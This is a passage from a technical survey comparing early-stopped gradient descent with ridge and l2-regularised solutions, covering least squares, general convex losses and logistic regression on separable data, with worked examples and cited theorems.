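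Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann (2026), in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures*, determine when ridge regression keeps its advantage for a particular $\beta_0$, without a prior. They study large problems, where the numbers of features and observations grow together, and compare all methods that multiply each least-squares coordinate by a continuous function of its eigenvalue, including ridge regression and gradient flow. Under some regularity conditions, tuned ridge regression is the best of these methods if and only if the signal is spread over the nonzero eigenvalues of the true feature covariance in proportion to how many directions have each eigenvalue. This condition can hold even when the features are correlated. If it fails, no ridge penalty reaches the best achievable risk, but gradient flow isn't necessarily the best method either.

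Some recent examples favor ridge regression too. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* analyses a model of kernel regression in which optimally tuned ridge regression attains the error bound, but gradient flow stopped at a finite time does not.

### New inputs and a fixed signal

Out-of-sample prediction risk is harder. The new inputs have some covariance $\Sigma$, and the squared bias of gradient flow becomes

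$$\beta_0^T e^{-t\hat\Sigma}\,\Sigma\,e^{-t\hat\Sigma}\beta_0 .$$

This does not split into separate directions, because $\Sigma$ and $\hat\Sigma$ generally have different eigenvectors. Averaging over a spherical prior replaces $\beta_0\beta_0^T$ with a multiple of the identity. The two exponentials then combine, and the scalar inequalities apply again, which gives the 1.6862 bound for the average out-of-sample risk. The proof fails for a fixed $\beta_0$, and Ali and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether the result held in that case.

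Without some link between the training inputs and the new ones, it does not hold. Take two directions with training eigenvalues 0.18 and 0.01, and let the true coordinates be 1 and −0.393. At $\lambda = 0.1$, ridge regression leaves out 0.357 of the first coordinate and 0.909 of the second, so its errors are 0.357 and −0.357. If all new inputs weight the two directions equally, the errors cancel and ridge regression predicts perfectly on average. Gradient flow at $t = 10$ has errors of 0.165 and −0.355, which do not cancel. With no noise, the ridge risk is zero and the flow's is not, so no constant can work at the matched settings. (Stopping at $t = 5.5$ would make the flow's errors cancel as well.)

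This example is artificial because the new inputs all lie on one line and the training inputs do not. Wu and colleagues rule out such cases by drawing both from the same distribution. Their theorem needs several assumptions:

- The outcomes follow a linear model plus noise, and the noise has mean zero and variance comparable to $\sigma^2$ whatever the input.
- After rescaling to remove correlations, the features are independent of one another and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, up to a constant.
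- The variance of the signal $x^T\beta_0$ is at most a constant times the noise variance.
- The coordinates of $\beta_0$ along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ have fixed sizes but random, uncorrelated signs.
- The ridge penalty is not negative, and the step size is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$.

Under these conditions, for every sample size and penalty, gradient descent has a stopping time at which its excess risk is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The probability that this bound fails shrinks exponentially as the sample size grows. The constant depends on the tails of the features and the signal-to-noise ratio, but not on the number of features or their covariance. Wu and colleagues do not give its value, which may be larger than 1.69.

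The assumption of random signs, made for technical reasons, is a weakness because the open question concerned one fixed $\beta_0$. Wu and colleagues call the independence assumption somewhat restrictive. If the feature distribution is symmetric instead, the same comparison holds for a fixed $\beta_0$, although the bounds then differ slightly in type. The gradient descent bound holds with high probability, while the ridge regression bound holds on average over training sets.

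The proof compares an upper bound for gradient descent with a known lower bound for ridge regression. Let $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and let $\beta_i$ be the matching coordinates of $\beta_0$. Both bounds have the form

$$\tilde\lambda^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\beta_i^2}{\mu_i} + \sum_{i>k}\mu_i\beta_i^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(k + \sum_{i>k}\frac{\mu_i^2}{\tilde\lambda^2}\right),$$

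where $k$ is the number of strong directions, those with eigenvalues above roughly $\tilde\lambda$. In a strong direction the method misses a fraction of about $\tilde\lambda/\mu_i$ of the signal, and in a weak one it misses nearly everything. The last term is variance, which counts each strong direction in full and each weak direction in part.

$\tilde\lambda$ is the effective penalty. For ridge regression it is $\lambda$ plus the sum of the weak eigenvalues divided by $n$, because many weak features together act like an additional ridge penalty. For gradient descent, $1/t$ replaces $\lambda$. Setting $t = 1/\lambda$ therefore makes the two expressions equal, and gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse. The exception is when the variance term is so large that the ridge bound stops growing with it. Ridge regression then has an excess risk of at least a constant times $\sigma^2$,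 and gradient descent can do comparably well with no training.

### Why tuning cannot rescue ridge regression

That upper bound can be far too high for gradient descent because it uses the bias of ridge regression, which falls much more slowly in strong directions. After time $t$, the squared-bias factor is $e^{-2ts}$ for gradient flow and $1/(1+ts)^2$ for ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/t$. Reducing this factor to one part in 10,000 takes $ts = 4.6$ for gradient flow and $ts = 99$ for ridge regression. A ridge penalty that small also fits much more noise in the weaker directions than gradient flow does.

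Suppose, in the three-eigenvalue example, that the whole signal lies along the strongest direction and has size $10\sigma/\sqrt n$. The best ridge penalty is about 0.14, which gives a risk of 4.48 in units of $\sigma^2/n$, including 1.5 from bias and 2.2 from noise in the two weaker directions. Gradient flow does best at about $t = 2.9$, where its risk is 2.20, about half that of ridge regression, including 0.3 from bias and 1.0 from noise in the weaker directions. If the same signal lies along the weakest direction instead, ridge regression has the lower risk, but only by 1%.

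Like gradient descent, principal component regression gains from distinguishing between strong and weak directions more sharply than ridge regression does. It fits the strong directions fully and ignores the others. According to Wu and colleagues, Dhillon and others showed in 2013 that the method's risk at the training inputs is at most four times that of ridge regression and can be much smaller.

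To show that the gap can grow without limit as data accumulate, Wu and colleagues use a standard family of problems, the power-law class. Two numbers describe it. The eigenvalues fall at least as fast as $i^{-a}$ for some $a > 1$, up to a constant, and the true coefficients satisfy

$$\sum_i \mu_i^{1-2r}\beta_i^2 \le \text{constant}$$

for some $r \ge 0$. With $r = 1/2$ this only says that $\beta_0$ has bounded length. Larger values of $r$ force the signal into the strong directions. In kernel regression, a large $r$ corresponds to a very smooth target function.

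A rough calculation gives the rates if we ignore the difference between $\hat\Sigma$ and $\Sigma$, which the actual proofs have to control. About $t^{1/a}$ eigenvalues exceed $1/t$, so the variance is about $t^{1/a}/n$ for both methods. The bias of gradient flow is

$$\sum_i e^{-2t\mu_i}\mu_i\beta_i^2 = \sum_i \left(e^{-2t\mu_i}\mu_i^{2r}\right)\mu_i^{1-2r}\beta_i^2 .$$

The bracket is largest when $\mu_i = r/t$, where it is of order $t^{-2r}$, so the bias is at most of that order. For ridge regression the bracket becomes $\mu_i^{2r}/(1+t\mu_i)^2$. If $r$ is at most 1, its maximum is also of order $t^{-2r}$. If $r$ is above 1, the bracket is largest for the largest $\mu_i$, and its maximum falls only as $t^{-2}$, however large $r$ is.

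When $a = 2$ and $r = 2$, gradient flow has a variance of order $t^{1/2}/n$ and a bias of order $t^{-4}$. Balancing them gives $t = n^{2/9}$ and an excess risk of order $n^{-8/9}$, or about $n^{-0.89}$. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/t$ has the same variance but a bias of order $t^{-2}$, so the best penalty is $\lambda = n^{-0.4}$ and the excess risk is of order $n^{-0.8}$.

Gradient descent achieves the rate $n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)}$ for all $a > 1$ and $r \ge 0$. This is the minimax rate, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate over the class. Ridge regression matches it for $r \le 1$. For larger $r$, ridge regression cannot achieve a better rate than $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$ on some problems in the class, whatever the penalty.

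The gap between the two rates is polynomial in $n$, but it often grows slowly. For $a = r = 2$, the ratio is $n^{4/45}$, which, ignoring constants, is a factor of 2.3 with 10,000 examples and 3.4 with a million. Throughout the power-law class, the ratio between the guaranteed rates stays below $n^{1/3}$, and it comes near that only when the eigenvalues decay slowly and the signal is very concentrated.

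Researchers on kernel methods call the limit on ridge regression the saturation effect. Yao and colleagues noticed in 2007 that early stopping might avoid it, but they were comparing upper bounds, and the bound for ridge regression could have been loose. *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves the missing lower bound, which shows that for sufficiently smooth targets, no choice of penalty improves the rate beyond a fixed limit. *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025) proves that saturation also occurs when the input dimension grows with the sample size, for certain combinations of smoothness and growth rate. In those cases, kernel gradient flow still achieves the minimax rate, up to factors smaller than any power of the dimension.

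The effect also appears with the two methods matched at $\lambda = 1/t$. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on a very smooth target, kernel gradient flow had a smaller maximum error over the input range than kernel ridge regression.

Under the assumptions above, a guarantee on the excess risk of ridge regression carries over to early-stopped gradient descent with a larger constant, but the reverse need not hold, even when ridge regression uses the best penalty. The guarantee for ridge regression may not carry over when the penalty is negative, which is the best choice for some problems with many features and little noise. Wu and colleagues leave that case open, but they conjecture that the guarantee would still carry over if gradient descent could take steps large enough to make the iterates oscillate while the training loss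 continues to fall.

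## Other convex losses: near in proportion, sometimes apart at the end

Least squares is unusually easy to analyze because the second derivatives of the loss form the same matrix, $X^TX/n$, at every point, so one set of eigenvectors splits the problem for the whole run. With logistic regression and other non-quadratic losses, the curvature changes as the parameters move. The directions then mix, and usually neither path has a formula. Any comparison has to rely on general properties of the loss instead, and assuming fewer properties gives weaker guarantees.

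### When the loss curves upward in every direction

*Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths* (Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar, 2018) considers a loss $f$ that is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction at every point is at most $M$ and at least $m > 0$, respectively. For least squares, $M$ and $m$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian.

They compare gradient flow from a zero start, $\theta(t)$, with the l2-regularised solution $\theta_\lambda$. Their pairing of time and penalty differs from the matching rule $\lambda = 1/t$:

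$$\lambda(t) = \frac{cm}{e^{cMt}-1}, \qquad c = \frac{2m}{m+M}.$$

With this pairing,

$$\|\theta(t) - \theta_{\lambda(t)}\| \le \frac{\|\nabla f(0)\|}{m}\left(e^{-mt} - \frac{\lambda(t)}{\lambda(t)+m}\right).$$

Both terms in the bracket also appear in least squares. Along a direction with curvature $m$, the fraction of the fit still missing is $e^{-mt}$ for gradient flow at time $t$ and $\lambda/(\lambda+m)$ for ridge regression. So the direction with the least curvature determines the bound. If $m = M$, the loss has the same curvature in every direction, the pairing makes the two fractions equal, and the paths coincide.

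One can prove the bound by comparing the velocities of the flow and the regularised solution. If both followed the negative gradient, strong convexity would shrink the distance between them at rate $m$ or faster. But the regularised solution follows the hybrid of gradient and Newton directions that Zhu and Liu describe, and this mismatch drives the two apart at a rate proportional to the gradient at the regularised solution. That gradient shrinks at least as fast as $\lambda/(\lambda+m)$. Integrating both effects over time gives the bracketed expression in the bound.

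Suggala and colleagues apply the bound to linear regression with many observations of independent features, where the curvature lies between 0.9 and 1.1. At $t=1$ the bound is then 0.066 times the length of the initial gradient, while the flow has moved roughly 0.6 times that length. If the curvature instead ranges from 0.1 to 1, which is still mild by the standards of real data, the bound at $t=1$ is 4.3 times the length of the initial gradient. The flow never speeds up, so it has moved at most 1.0 times that length by then, and the bound is useless. By $t=50$ the bound has fallen to 0.07 times that length, but by then the flow has almost reached the minimum.

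Part of the gap comes from how $\lambda$ is paired with $t$. For short times the pairing gives $\lambda \approx (m/M)/t$, which in the second example is a tenth of $1/t$, so the regularised solution is much further along than the flow. Suggala and colleagues expect that a better pairing would tighten the bound.

A more serious limit is that the bound requires $m > 0$. With more parameters than examples, the least-squares loss is flat in some directions, so $m = 0$ and the bound is infinite. The logistic loss has the same problem because it flattens far from the origin. Qian and Qian (2019), in *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses*, still listed general convex losses as an open case.

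### A bound for every smooth convex loss

We can drop strong convexity if we measure the distance relative to how far gradient descent has travelled. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove such a bound in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

Let $f$ be convex and $M$-smooth, and run gradient descent from zero with a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/M$. Take any comparison point $z$ and look at one step, from $w_j$ to $w_{j+1}$:

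$$\|w_{j+1}-z\|^2 = \|w_j - z\|^2 - 2\eta\,\nabla f(w_j)\cdot(w_j - z) + \eta^2\|\nabla f(w_j)\|^2 .$$

Convexity makes the middle term at most $-2\eta\,(f(w_j) - f(z))$. Smoothness ensures that the step lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla f(w_j)\|^2$, so the last term is at most $2\eta\,(f(w_j) - f(w_{j+1}))$. Together,

$$\|w_{j+1}-z\|^2 \le \|w_j-z\|^2 - 2\eta\,\big(f(w_{j+1}) - f(z)\big).$$

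Now add this up over all the steps. The loss never rises, so the final loss is no larger than any earlier one. Writing $w$ for the last iterate, $t$ for the elapsed time and $\lambda = 1/t$, we get the inequality that Paik and colleagues also build on:

$$f(w) - f(z) \le \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|z\|^2 - \|w-z\|^2\right).$$

Let $u$ be the l2-regularised solution for this same $\lambda$, and set $z = u$. The penalty gives the regularised objective a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, however flat $f$ is. Moving from its minimum $u$ to $w$ must therefore raise it by at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-u\|^2$:

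$$f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 \ge f(u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-u\|^2 .$$

One inequality bounds $f(w) - f(u)$ from above and the other from below. Putting them together removes the loss altogether, because the prefactors agree at $\lambda = 1/t$. What remains is

$$2\|w-u\|^2 \le \|w\|^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|w-u\| \le 0.707\,\|w\| .$$

The other claims follow by geometry. The regularised solution $u$ lies in a ball around the gradient descent iterate $w$ whose radius is 0.707 times the length of $w$. A line from the origin that just touches this ball makes an angle with $w$ whose sine is 0.707, so $u$ and $w$ can be at most 45 degrees apart. Every point in the ball is between 0.293 and 1.707 times as long as $w$, so $w$ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as $u$. The largest angle and the extreme lengths can't occur together, because a 45-degree angle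 requires $u$ to be exactly 0.707 times as long as $w$, while the extreme lengths require the two vectors to point the same way.

The theorem holds at every stopping time and assumes nothing about the data. It covers even losses with no minimum, such as the logistic loss on linearly separable classes. It is weak for least squares, where exact calculation shows that the distance is at most 23% of the iterate's length for gradient flow, and at most half of it for gradient descent with any step size the theorem covers.

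Wu and colleagues say the theorem cannot be improved without further assumptions, because for some convex losses the two paths end at different points. These examples rule out any general bound that shrinks to zero as training goes on, but they leave open whether 0.707 is the smallest possible constant.

### Paths that end in different places

When a convex loss has more than one minimiser, the regularisation path ends at the one closest to zero. Suggala and colleagues prove this, as do Zhu and Liu. Gradient descent from zero also ends there if the minimisers form an affine set, such as a point or an entire line or plane. Paik and colleagues derive this from the fact that gradient descent with small steps never moves farther from any minimiser.

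Suppose the minimisers form an infinite line, and consider one very far to the right. Descent starts at a fixed distance from the line, which adds almost nothing to its distance from such a remote point. So if descent drifted left on its way down, it would end up further from that minimiser than it began, which cannot happen. A minimiser far to the left rules out drift to the right in the same way. If the line ends on one side, there are no remote minimisers on that side, so descent can drift away from the end.

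Suggala and colleagues found a case where the two paths end at different points. Their loss is $(x+1)^2/(y+100)$ for $y > -100$, both paths start from $(2, 1)$, and the penalty measures distance from that point. Every point with $x = -1$ is a minimiser, and the penalised path ends at the nearest one, $(-1, 1)$. Gradient flow keeps $(y+100)^2 + \frac12(x+1)^2$ constant, so it ends at $(-1, 1.022)$. The gap is small because the paths are about a hundred units from the boundary $y = -100$.

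Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, put the edge right where it matters. Their minimisers are the points $(a, 1)$ with $a \ge 0$, a horizontal half-line that starts directly above the origin. The loss is half the squared distance to this half-line,

$$f(w) = \frac12\min_{a\ge 0}\,(w - v_a)^T\Sigma\,(w-v_a), \qquad v_a = \begin{pmatrix} a\\ 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \frac12\\ \frac12 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

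where $\Sigma$ distorts the way distance is measured. The loss is convex with curvature at most 1.5, so the 45-degree theorem applies. The shortest minimiser is $(0,1)$.

We can solve gradient flow from zero exactly. If $a$ could take any value, the closest point of the line in this distorted distance would have $a = w_1 + \frac12(w_2 - 1)$. At the origin that is $-\frac12$, which the half-line does not allow, so the closest allowed point is its end, $(0, 1)$. As long as this remains true, the flow is that of an ordinary quadratic with its minimum at $(0,1)$. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 1.5 along the direction $(1,1)$ and 0.5 along $(1,-1)$, which gives

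$$w_1 = \tfrac12\left(e^{-t/2} - e^{-3t/2}\right), \qquad w_2 = 1 - \tfrac12\left(e^{-t/2} + e^{-3t/2}\right).$$

The flow first moves up and to the right because the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ couple the two coordinates. On the plain quadratic, it would later turn back to the left and converge to $(0,1)$. But with these formulas, $w_1 + \frac12(w_2-1)$ equals $\frac14 e^{-t/2} - \frac34 e^{-3t/2}$, which reaches zero when $e^t = 3$.

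The phase changes at $t = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when the flow is at $(0.192, 0.615)$ and would otherwise have begun to turn back. From then on, the closest minimiser moves along the half-line with the flow, and the gradient is $\left(0, \frac34(w_2-1)\right)$. The flow therefore rises vertically and ends at $(1/(3\sqrt3), 1) \approx (0.192, 1)$.

The regularised solution behaves differently. For every penalty its closest minimiser is the end of the half-line, so it has a single formula,

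$$u = \frac{1}{(\lambda+\frac12)(\lambda+\frac32)}\begin{pmatrix}\lambda/2\\ \lambda + \frac34\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its first coordinate grows to 0.134 near $\lambda = 0.87$ and then falls back to zero. Even a tiny penalty favours the shorter of two minimisers, whereas the unpenalised loss is flat along the half-line, so there is no pull back towards the half-line's end.

| Time $t$ | Gradient flow | Regularised solution at $\lambda = 1/t$ | Distance, as a share of the flow's length | Angle between them |
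|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.192, 0.585) | (0.133, 0.467) | 21% | 2° |
| 5 | (0.192, 0.979) | (0.084, 0.798) | 21% | 5° |
| 50 | (0.192, 1.000) | (0.013, 0.974) | 18% | 10° |
| No limit | (0.192, 1) | (0, 1) | 19% | 11° |

The distance peaks near $t = 2.5$, at about 23% of the flow's length, so this example stays well within the theorem's limits of 71% for distance and 45 degrees for angle. It also shows that the gap can persist forever.

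Finite steps make the drift larger. Gradient descent with step size 0.2 ends at $(0.211, 1)$. With the largest step the theorem covers, $2/3$, the first step lands on $(0.333, 0.667)$ and the run ends at $(0.333, 1)$. The step size therefore helps determine which minimiser gradient descent finds, whereas in least squares it does not affect the end point as long as descent converges. Dauber and colleagues also control the end point by moving the edges of the half-line, and use this to argue against regularisers other than the l2 penalty.

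### What a distance bound is worth on new data

Suppose that the loss on each example is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving the parameters by some distance changes the loss by at most $L$ times that distance. The population loss $F$ is an average of such losses and inherits the property, so

$$|F(w) - F(u)| \le L\,\|w-u\| .$$

This argument needs no statistics or model of the data, but it carries a useful guarantee from the regularised solution over to gradient descent only if the bound on the difference in $F$ is as small as the accuracy we want. The general theorem gives only $0.707\,L\|w\|$. The same Lipschitz property shows that $F(w)$ and $F(0)$ differ by at most $L\|w\|$, so the argument does not rule out that the regularised solution differs from the trained model almost as much as an untrained model does.

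When $L = 1$ and the iterate has length 1, the transfer argument allows a difference of up to 0.71 in population loss, whatever the sample size. For one-pass SGD on such losses, Dauber and colleagues quote the standard guarantee that the excess risk is at most $1/\sqrt n$ when the best solution has length 1. With 10,000 examples, that bound is 0.01.

A large distance between end points doesn't prove that their risks differ, either. If every example had the loss from the half-line problem, the end points $(0.192, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ would both have the lowest possible loss on new data.

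Error bounds for ridge regression transfer to gradient flow when the distance between the two estimates becomes small. Suggala and colleagues use their strongly convex bound to show this for linear regression with independent normal features. There, the curvature of the training loss stays between 0.9 and 1.1 with high probability once the number of observations is some multiple of $p \log p$, where $p$ is the number of features. Combining the small distance with known error bounds for ridge regression gives a stopping rule for gradient flow that achieves the same error rate.

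An alternative is to show that the algorithm is stable, meaning that swapping one training example barely changes its output. Suggala and colleagues note that the stability results they compare against for strongly convex problems require the loss on every example to be strongly convex. This never holds in linear regression with more than one feature, because the loss on a single example is flat in some directions. Their own approach needs strong convexity only for the average loss, but it also needs $m$ and $M$ to be close.

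The bound on lengths is often more useful than the bound on distance. If a model's loss depends on the parameters only through a linear prediction $x^Tw$, the largest difference between training and population loss among all vectors up to length $W$ is roughly proportional to $W/\sqrt n$. A vector 3.4 times as long has a margin of error 3.4 times as large, which still shrinks to zero as the sample size $n$ grows. Wu and colleagues use this to show that their risk bounds for early-stopped gradient descent in logistic regression extend easily to the l2-regularised solution.

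The step relies on the prediction being linear. Dauber and colleagues recall a 2009 result by Shalev-Shwartz and others that, for general convex Lipschitz losses, a vector of bounded length can minimise the training loss and still do badly on new data. In that setting, two vectors having similar lengths does not guarantee that either will do well on new data.

### Bounding the risk without the other path

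Comparing the two paths is so lossy that it makes sense to skip that step. The inequality behind the 45-degree theorem holds for any comparison point $z$, and Paik and colleagues take $z$ to be a good predictor instead of the regularised solution.

They work with generalised linear models, a family that includes linear, logistic and Poisson regression. The training loss $f$ is the negative log-likelihood per observation, and the risk is the expected value of the same loss on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the vector of noise in the training outcomes, each outcome minus its mean. In these models the outcomes enter the loss only through a term that is linear in the parameters, so risk and training loss differ by a simple amount:

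$$\text{Risk}(\theta) = f(\theta) + \frac1n\,\varepsilon^TX\theta .$$

Write $g = X^T\varepsilon/n$ and substitute this into the inequality for the gradient descent iterate $w$ at time $t$:

$$\text{Risk}(w) - \text{Risk}(z) \le g\cdot(w-z) + \frac{1}{2t}\left(\|z\|^2 - \|w-z\|^2\right).$$

The noise term is at most $\|g\|\,\|w-z\|$, which grows in proportion to the distance between $w$ and $z$. The negative term grows with the square of that distance and eventually wins. The worst case is $\|w-z\| = t\|g\|$, and it gives

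$$\text{Risk}(w) - \text{Risk}(z) \le \frac{\|z\|^2}{2t} + \frac{t}{2}\|g\|^2 .$$

As in the bias and variance trade-off, one term falls with time and the other rises. The best stopping time is $b/\|g\|$, when the excess risk over the best vector of length at most $b$ is at most $b\|g\|$. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $d$ features of unit variance, $\|g\|$ is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. For logistic regression $\sigma$ is at most one half. Taking $\sigma = 1/2$, with 100 features, 10,000 observations and $b = 1$, the best stopping time is about $t = 20$ and the bound on the excess risk is about 0.05.

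This argument uses no penalty, so it does not matter whether the two paths end at different points. The model need not be correct either, because the argument uses only the means of the outcomes and the size of the noise. Paik and colleagues obtain the same rate, $b\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, by starting from the definition of the l2-regularised solution instead of the descent inequality. In their experiments on linear, logistic and Poisson regression, the risks and paths of the two methods agreed closely.

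Equal upper bounds do not imply equal risks, however. In linear regression, gradient descent can beat the best ridge penalty by a factor that grows with the sample size, and these bounds are too coarse to show the difference. They can also be far above the actual risk. With $\sigma = b = 1$ and the same 100 features and 10,000 observations, the bound for linear regression is 0.1, while unregularised least squares has an expected excess risk of $\sigma^2d/(2n) = 0.005$. The bound is more useful when there are more features than observations but most of them have small variance, because the size of $\|g\|$ depends on the sum of the feature variances, not on their number, and so can stay small even when the unregularised fit is useless.

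## Logistic regression on separable data

Logistic regression predicts a label $y = \pm 1$ by turning a linear score $x^Tw$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-x^Tw})$ that $y = +1$. The training loss is the average of $\ln(1+e^{-m_i})$ over the examples, where $m_i = y_i x_i^Tw$ is the margin of example $i$. A positive margin means that the score has the right sign. The data are linearly separable if some $w$ gives every example a positive margin. This is always true when the feature vectors are linearly independent, because some $w$ then solves $x_i^Tw = y_i$ for all $i$, which makes every margin equal to 1. When there are more features than examples, the feature vectors are usually linearly independent, so the data are usually separable.

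### Two paths without an end point

Doubling a separating vector doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The loss can therefore get as close to zero as we like but never reaches it, so it has no minimiser. Gradient descent with small steps still drives the loss towards zero, so the iterates grow without limit. The l2-regularised solution also grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero.

For a single example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, gradient flow solves $\dot w = 1/(1+e^w)$, which gives $e^w + w = t + 1$, so $w$ is close to $\ln t$. The regularised solution satisfies $\lambda w = 1/(1+e^w)$, and at $\lambda = 1/t$ it is close to $\ln t - \ln\ln t$. At $t = 10^6$ the two solutions are 13.8 and 11.4. Under the matching rule $\lambda = 1/t$, the gap grows without bound, even in one dimension. A lighter penalty of about $1/(t\ln t)$ closes it, so in the sharper results for separable data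 $\lambda$ depends on $t$ in some other way.

Since the lengths diverge, we first compare directions. For a unit vector, the margin of an example is its distance from the boundary between the classes. The maximum-margin direction is the unit vector that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. This vector is unique. If two different unit vectors tied, their average would have at least the same smallest margin but a length below 1, so rescaling it to length 1 would make its smallest margin larger than theirs.

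Descent heads in this direction because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. Each example contributes to the gradient with weight $1/(1+e^{m_i})$, which is close to $e^{-m_i}$ when the margin $m_i$ is large. As $w$ grows, the examples nearest the boundary therefore come to dominate the gradient. If one example lies 0.1 closer to the boundary than another, its weight is about 2.7 times as large when $w$ has length 10 and about 22,000 times as large when $w$ has length 100.

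The direction converges very slowly, though. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) shows that the rate is $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which, ignoring constants, is 0.19 at $t = 10^6$ and still 0.12 at $t = 10^{12}$. Suggala and colleagues prove that, for the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, the regularised solutions also approach the maximum margin at a logarithmic rate.

### The same direction for both

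That both paths end up pointing the same way is no accident of the logistic loss. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, consider linear classifiers trained with any differentiable loss that is convex and strictly decreases to zero as the margin grows. Let $\bar w(B)$ be the vector with the lowest training loss among those of length at most $B$. When the loss has no minimiser, these vectors trace the same curve as the l2-regularised solutions. If gradient descent uses small enough steps, then

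$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{w_t}{\|w_t\|} = \lim_{B\to\infty}\frac{\bar w(B)}{B}$$

whenever either limit exists.

Suppose first that gradient descent converges to a direction $\bar u$. A small descent step never moves the iterate away from a point with lower loss. While the iterates are shorter than $B$, $\bar w(B)$ has a loss at least as low as theirs, so their distance to $\bar w(B)$ cannot increase. Now suppose $\bar w(B)$ were 30 degrees away from $\bar u$ for some very large $B$. The iterates move outward almost exactly along $\bar u$, so they would be about $0.50B$ from $\bar w(B)$ when their length was $0.87B$, and about $0.52B$ from it when their length reached $B$. This contradicts the fact that the distance cannot increase. The same contradiction arises for any fixed angle. This half of the proof works for every convex function that is bounded below and has no minimiser.

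Suppose instead that the regularisation path converges to $\bar u$. Ji and colleagues show that $\bar u$ must give every example a positive margin. Once $w$ is long enough, the best vector of the same length points almost exactly along $\bar u$, so the vector $(1+\alpha)\|w\|\bar u$, which is slightly longer, has a loss no higher than that of $w$. This holds for any fixed $\alpha > 0$. Convexity then implies that gradient flow moves at least partly towards this vector, and rearranging gives

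$$\dot w\cdot\bar u \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\frac{d}{dt}\|w\| .$$

For every unit of length the flow gains, it gains nearly a unit along $\bar u$. As the length goes to infinity, the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\bar u$ is eventually at least $1/(1+\alpha)$. Since $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily small, the angle goes to zero.

The theorem does not guarantee that the shared direction has a large margin. Losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic and exponential losses, always lead to the maximum-margin direction. With the loss $1/m$, an example with twice the margin of another has a quarter of its weight in the gradient however long $w$ gets, so many distant examples can outweigh a few near ones. Ji and colleagues construct data where the maximum margin is constant but the limit under this loss has a margin of order $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.01 with 10,000 examples. They also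 construct a loss that switches between $e^{-m}$ and $1/m$ infinitely often, for which neither path converges to a direction.

The result extends to data that are only partly separable, where the examples split into a separable group and a remainder. The components of both paths within the space spanned by the remainder converge to the same finite point. The components perpendicular to that space go to infinity, and if either has a limiting direction, the other has the same one.

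These results concern very late stopping, and Ji and colleagues leave open what happens when training stops much earlier. Gradient descent can reach the same limit by different paths. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization*, start it from a vector whose length $R$ is large, as it might be after training on an earlier task. Gradient descent first corrects the misclassified examples and then increases the smallest margin. In one of their constructions, the model classifies a held-out example correctly with almost no loss at the start and end of training, but the loss on that example rises to about $R/25$ in between.

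### How far apart the paths end up

Two paths can share a direction and still be far apart, because even a small angle between two very long vectors can leave a large gap. The 45-degree theorem doesn't rule this out, since it only limits the distance to 71% of a length that goes to infinity. In the same paper on logistic regression, Wu and colleagues find that the distance can either shrink or grow.

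The distance between the gradient descent iterate and the regularised solution depends on whether the support vectors span the same space as all the examples. The support vectors are the examples with positive weight when the maximum-margin vector is written as a weighted sum of the vectors $y_ix_i$ with no negative weights. If they span that space, one can choose a penalty $\lambda(t)$ for each stopping time so that the distance goes to zero, even though the lengths of both vectors grow without bound.

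To see why, we can split $w$ into a coordinate along the maximum-margin direction and a sideways part. Under the condition, every sideways move within the span of the data lowers the margin of at least one of the nearest examples by an amount proportional to the move. The sideways part therefore stays bounded, and on both paths it converges to the same finite point, where the sideways gradients from the nearest examples cancel. The coordinate along the maximum-margin direction grows to infinity on both paths. It grows continuously on the regularisation path, so some penalty always matches the other path's value exactly. With that penalty, the two solutions differ only in their sideways parts, and this difference goes to zero.

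Wu and colleagues show what happens without the condition in a problem with two examples, both labelled $+1$:

$$x_1 = (\gamma, 0), \qquad x_2 = (\gamma, \gamma_2), \qquad 0 < \gamma_2 < \gamma < 1 .$$

The maximum-margin direction is $(1, 0)$, and both examples have margin $\gamma$ there. But $(1, 0)$ is a multiple of $x_1$ alone, so $x_2$ gets zero weight and is not a support vector. The only support vector, $x_1$, therefore does not span the plane that the data span. Increasing the second coordinate of $w$ does not change the loss on $x_1$ and always reduces the loss on $x_2$, so that coordinate grows without bound.

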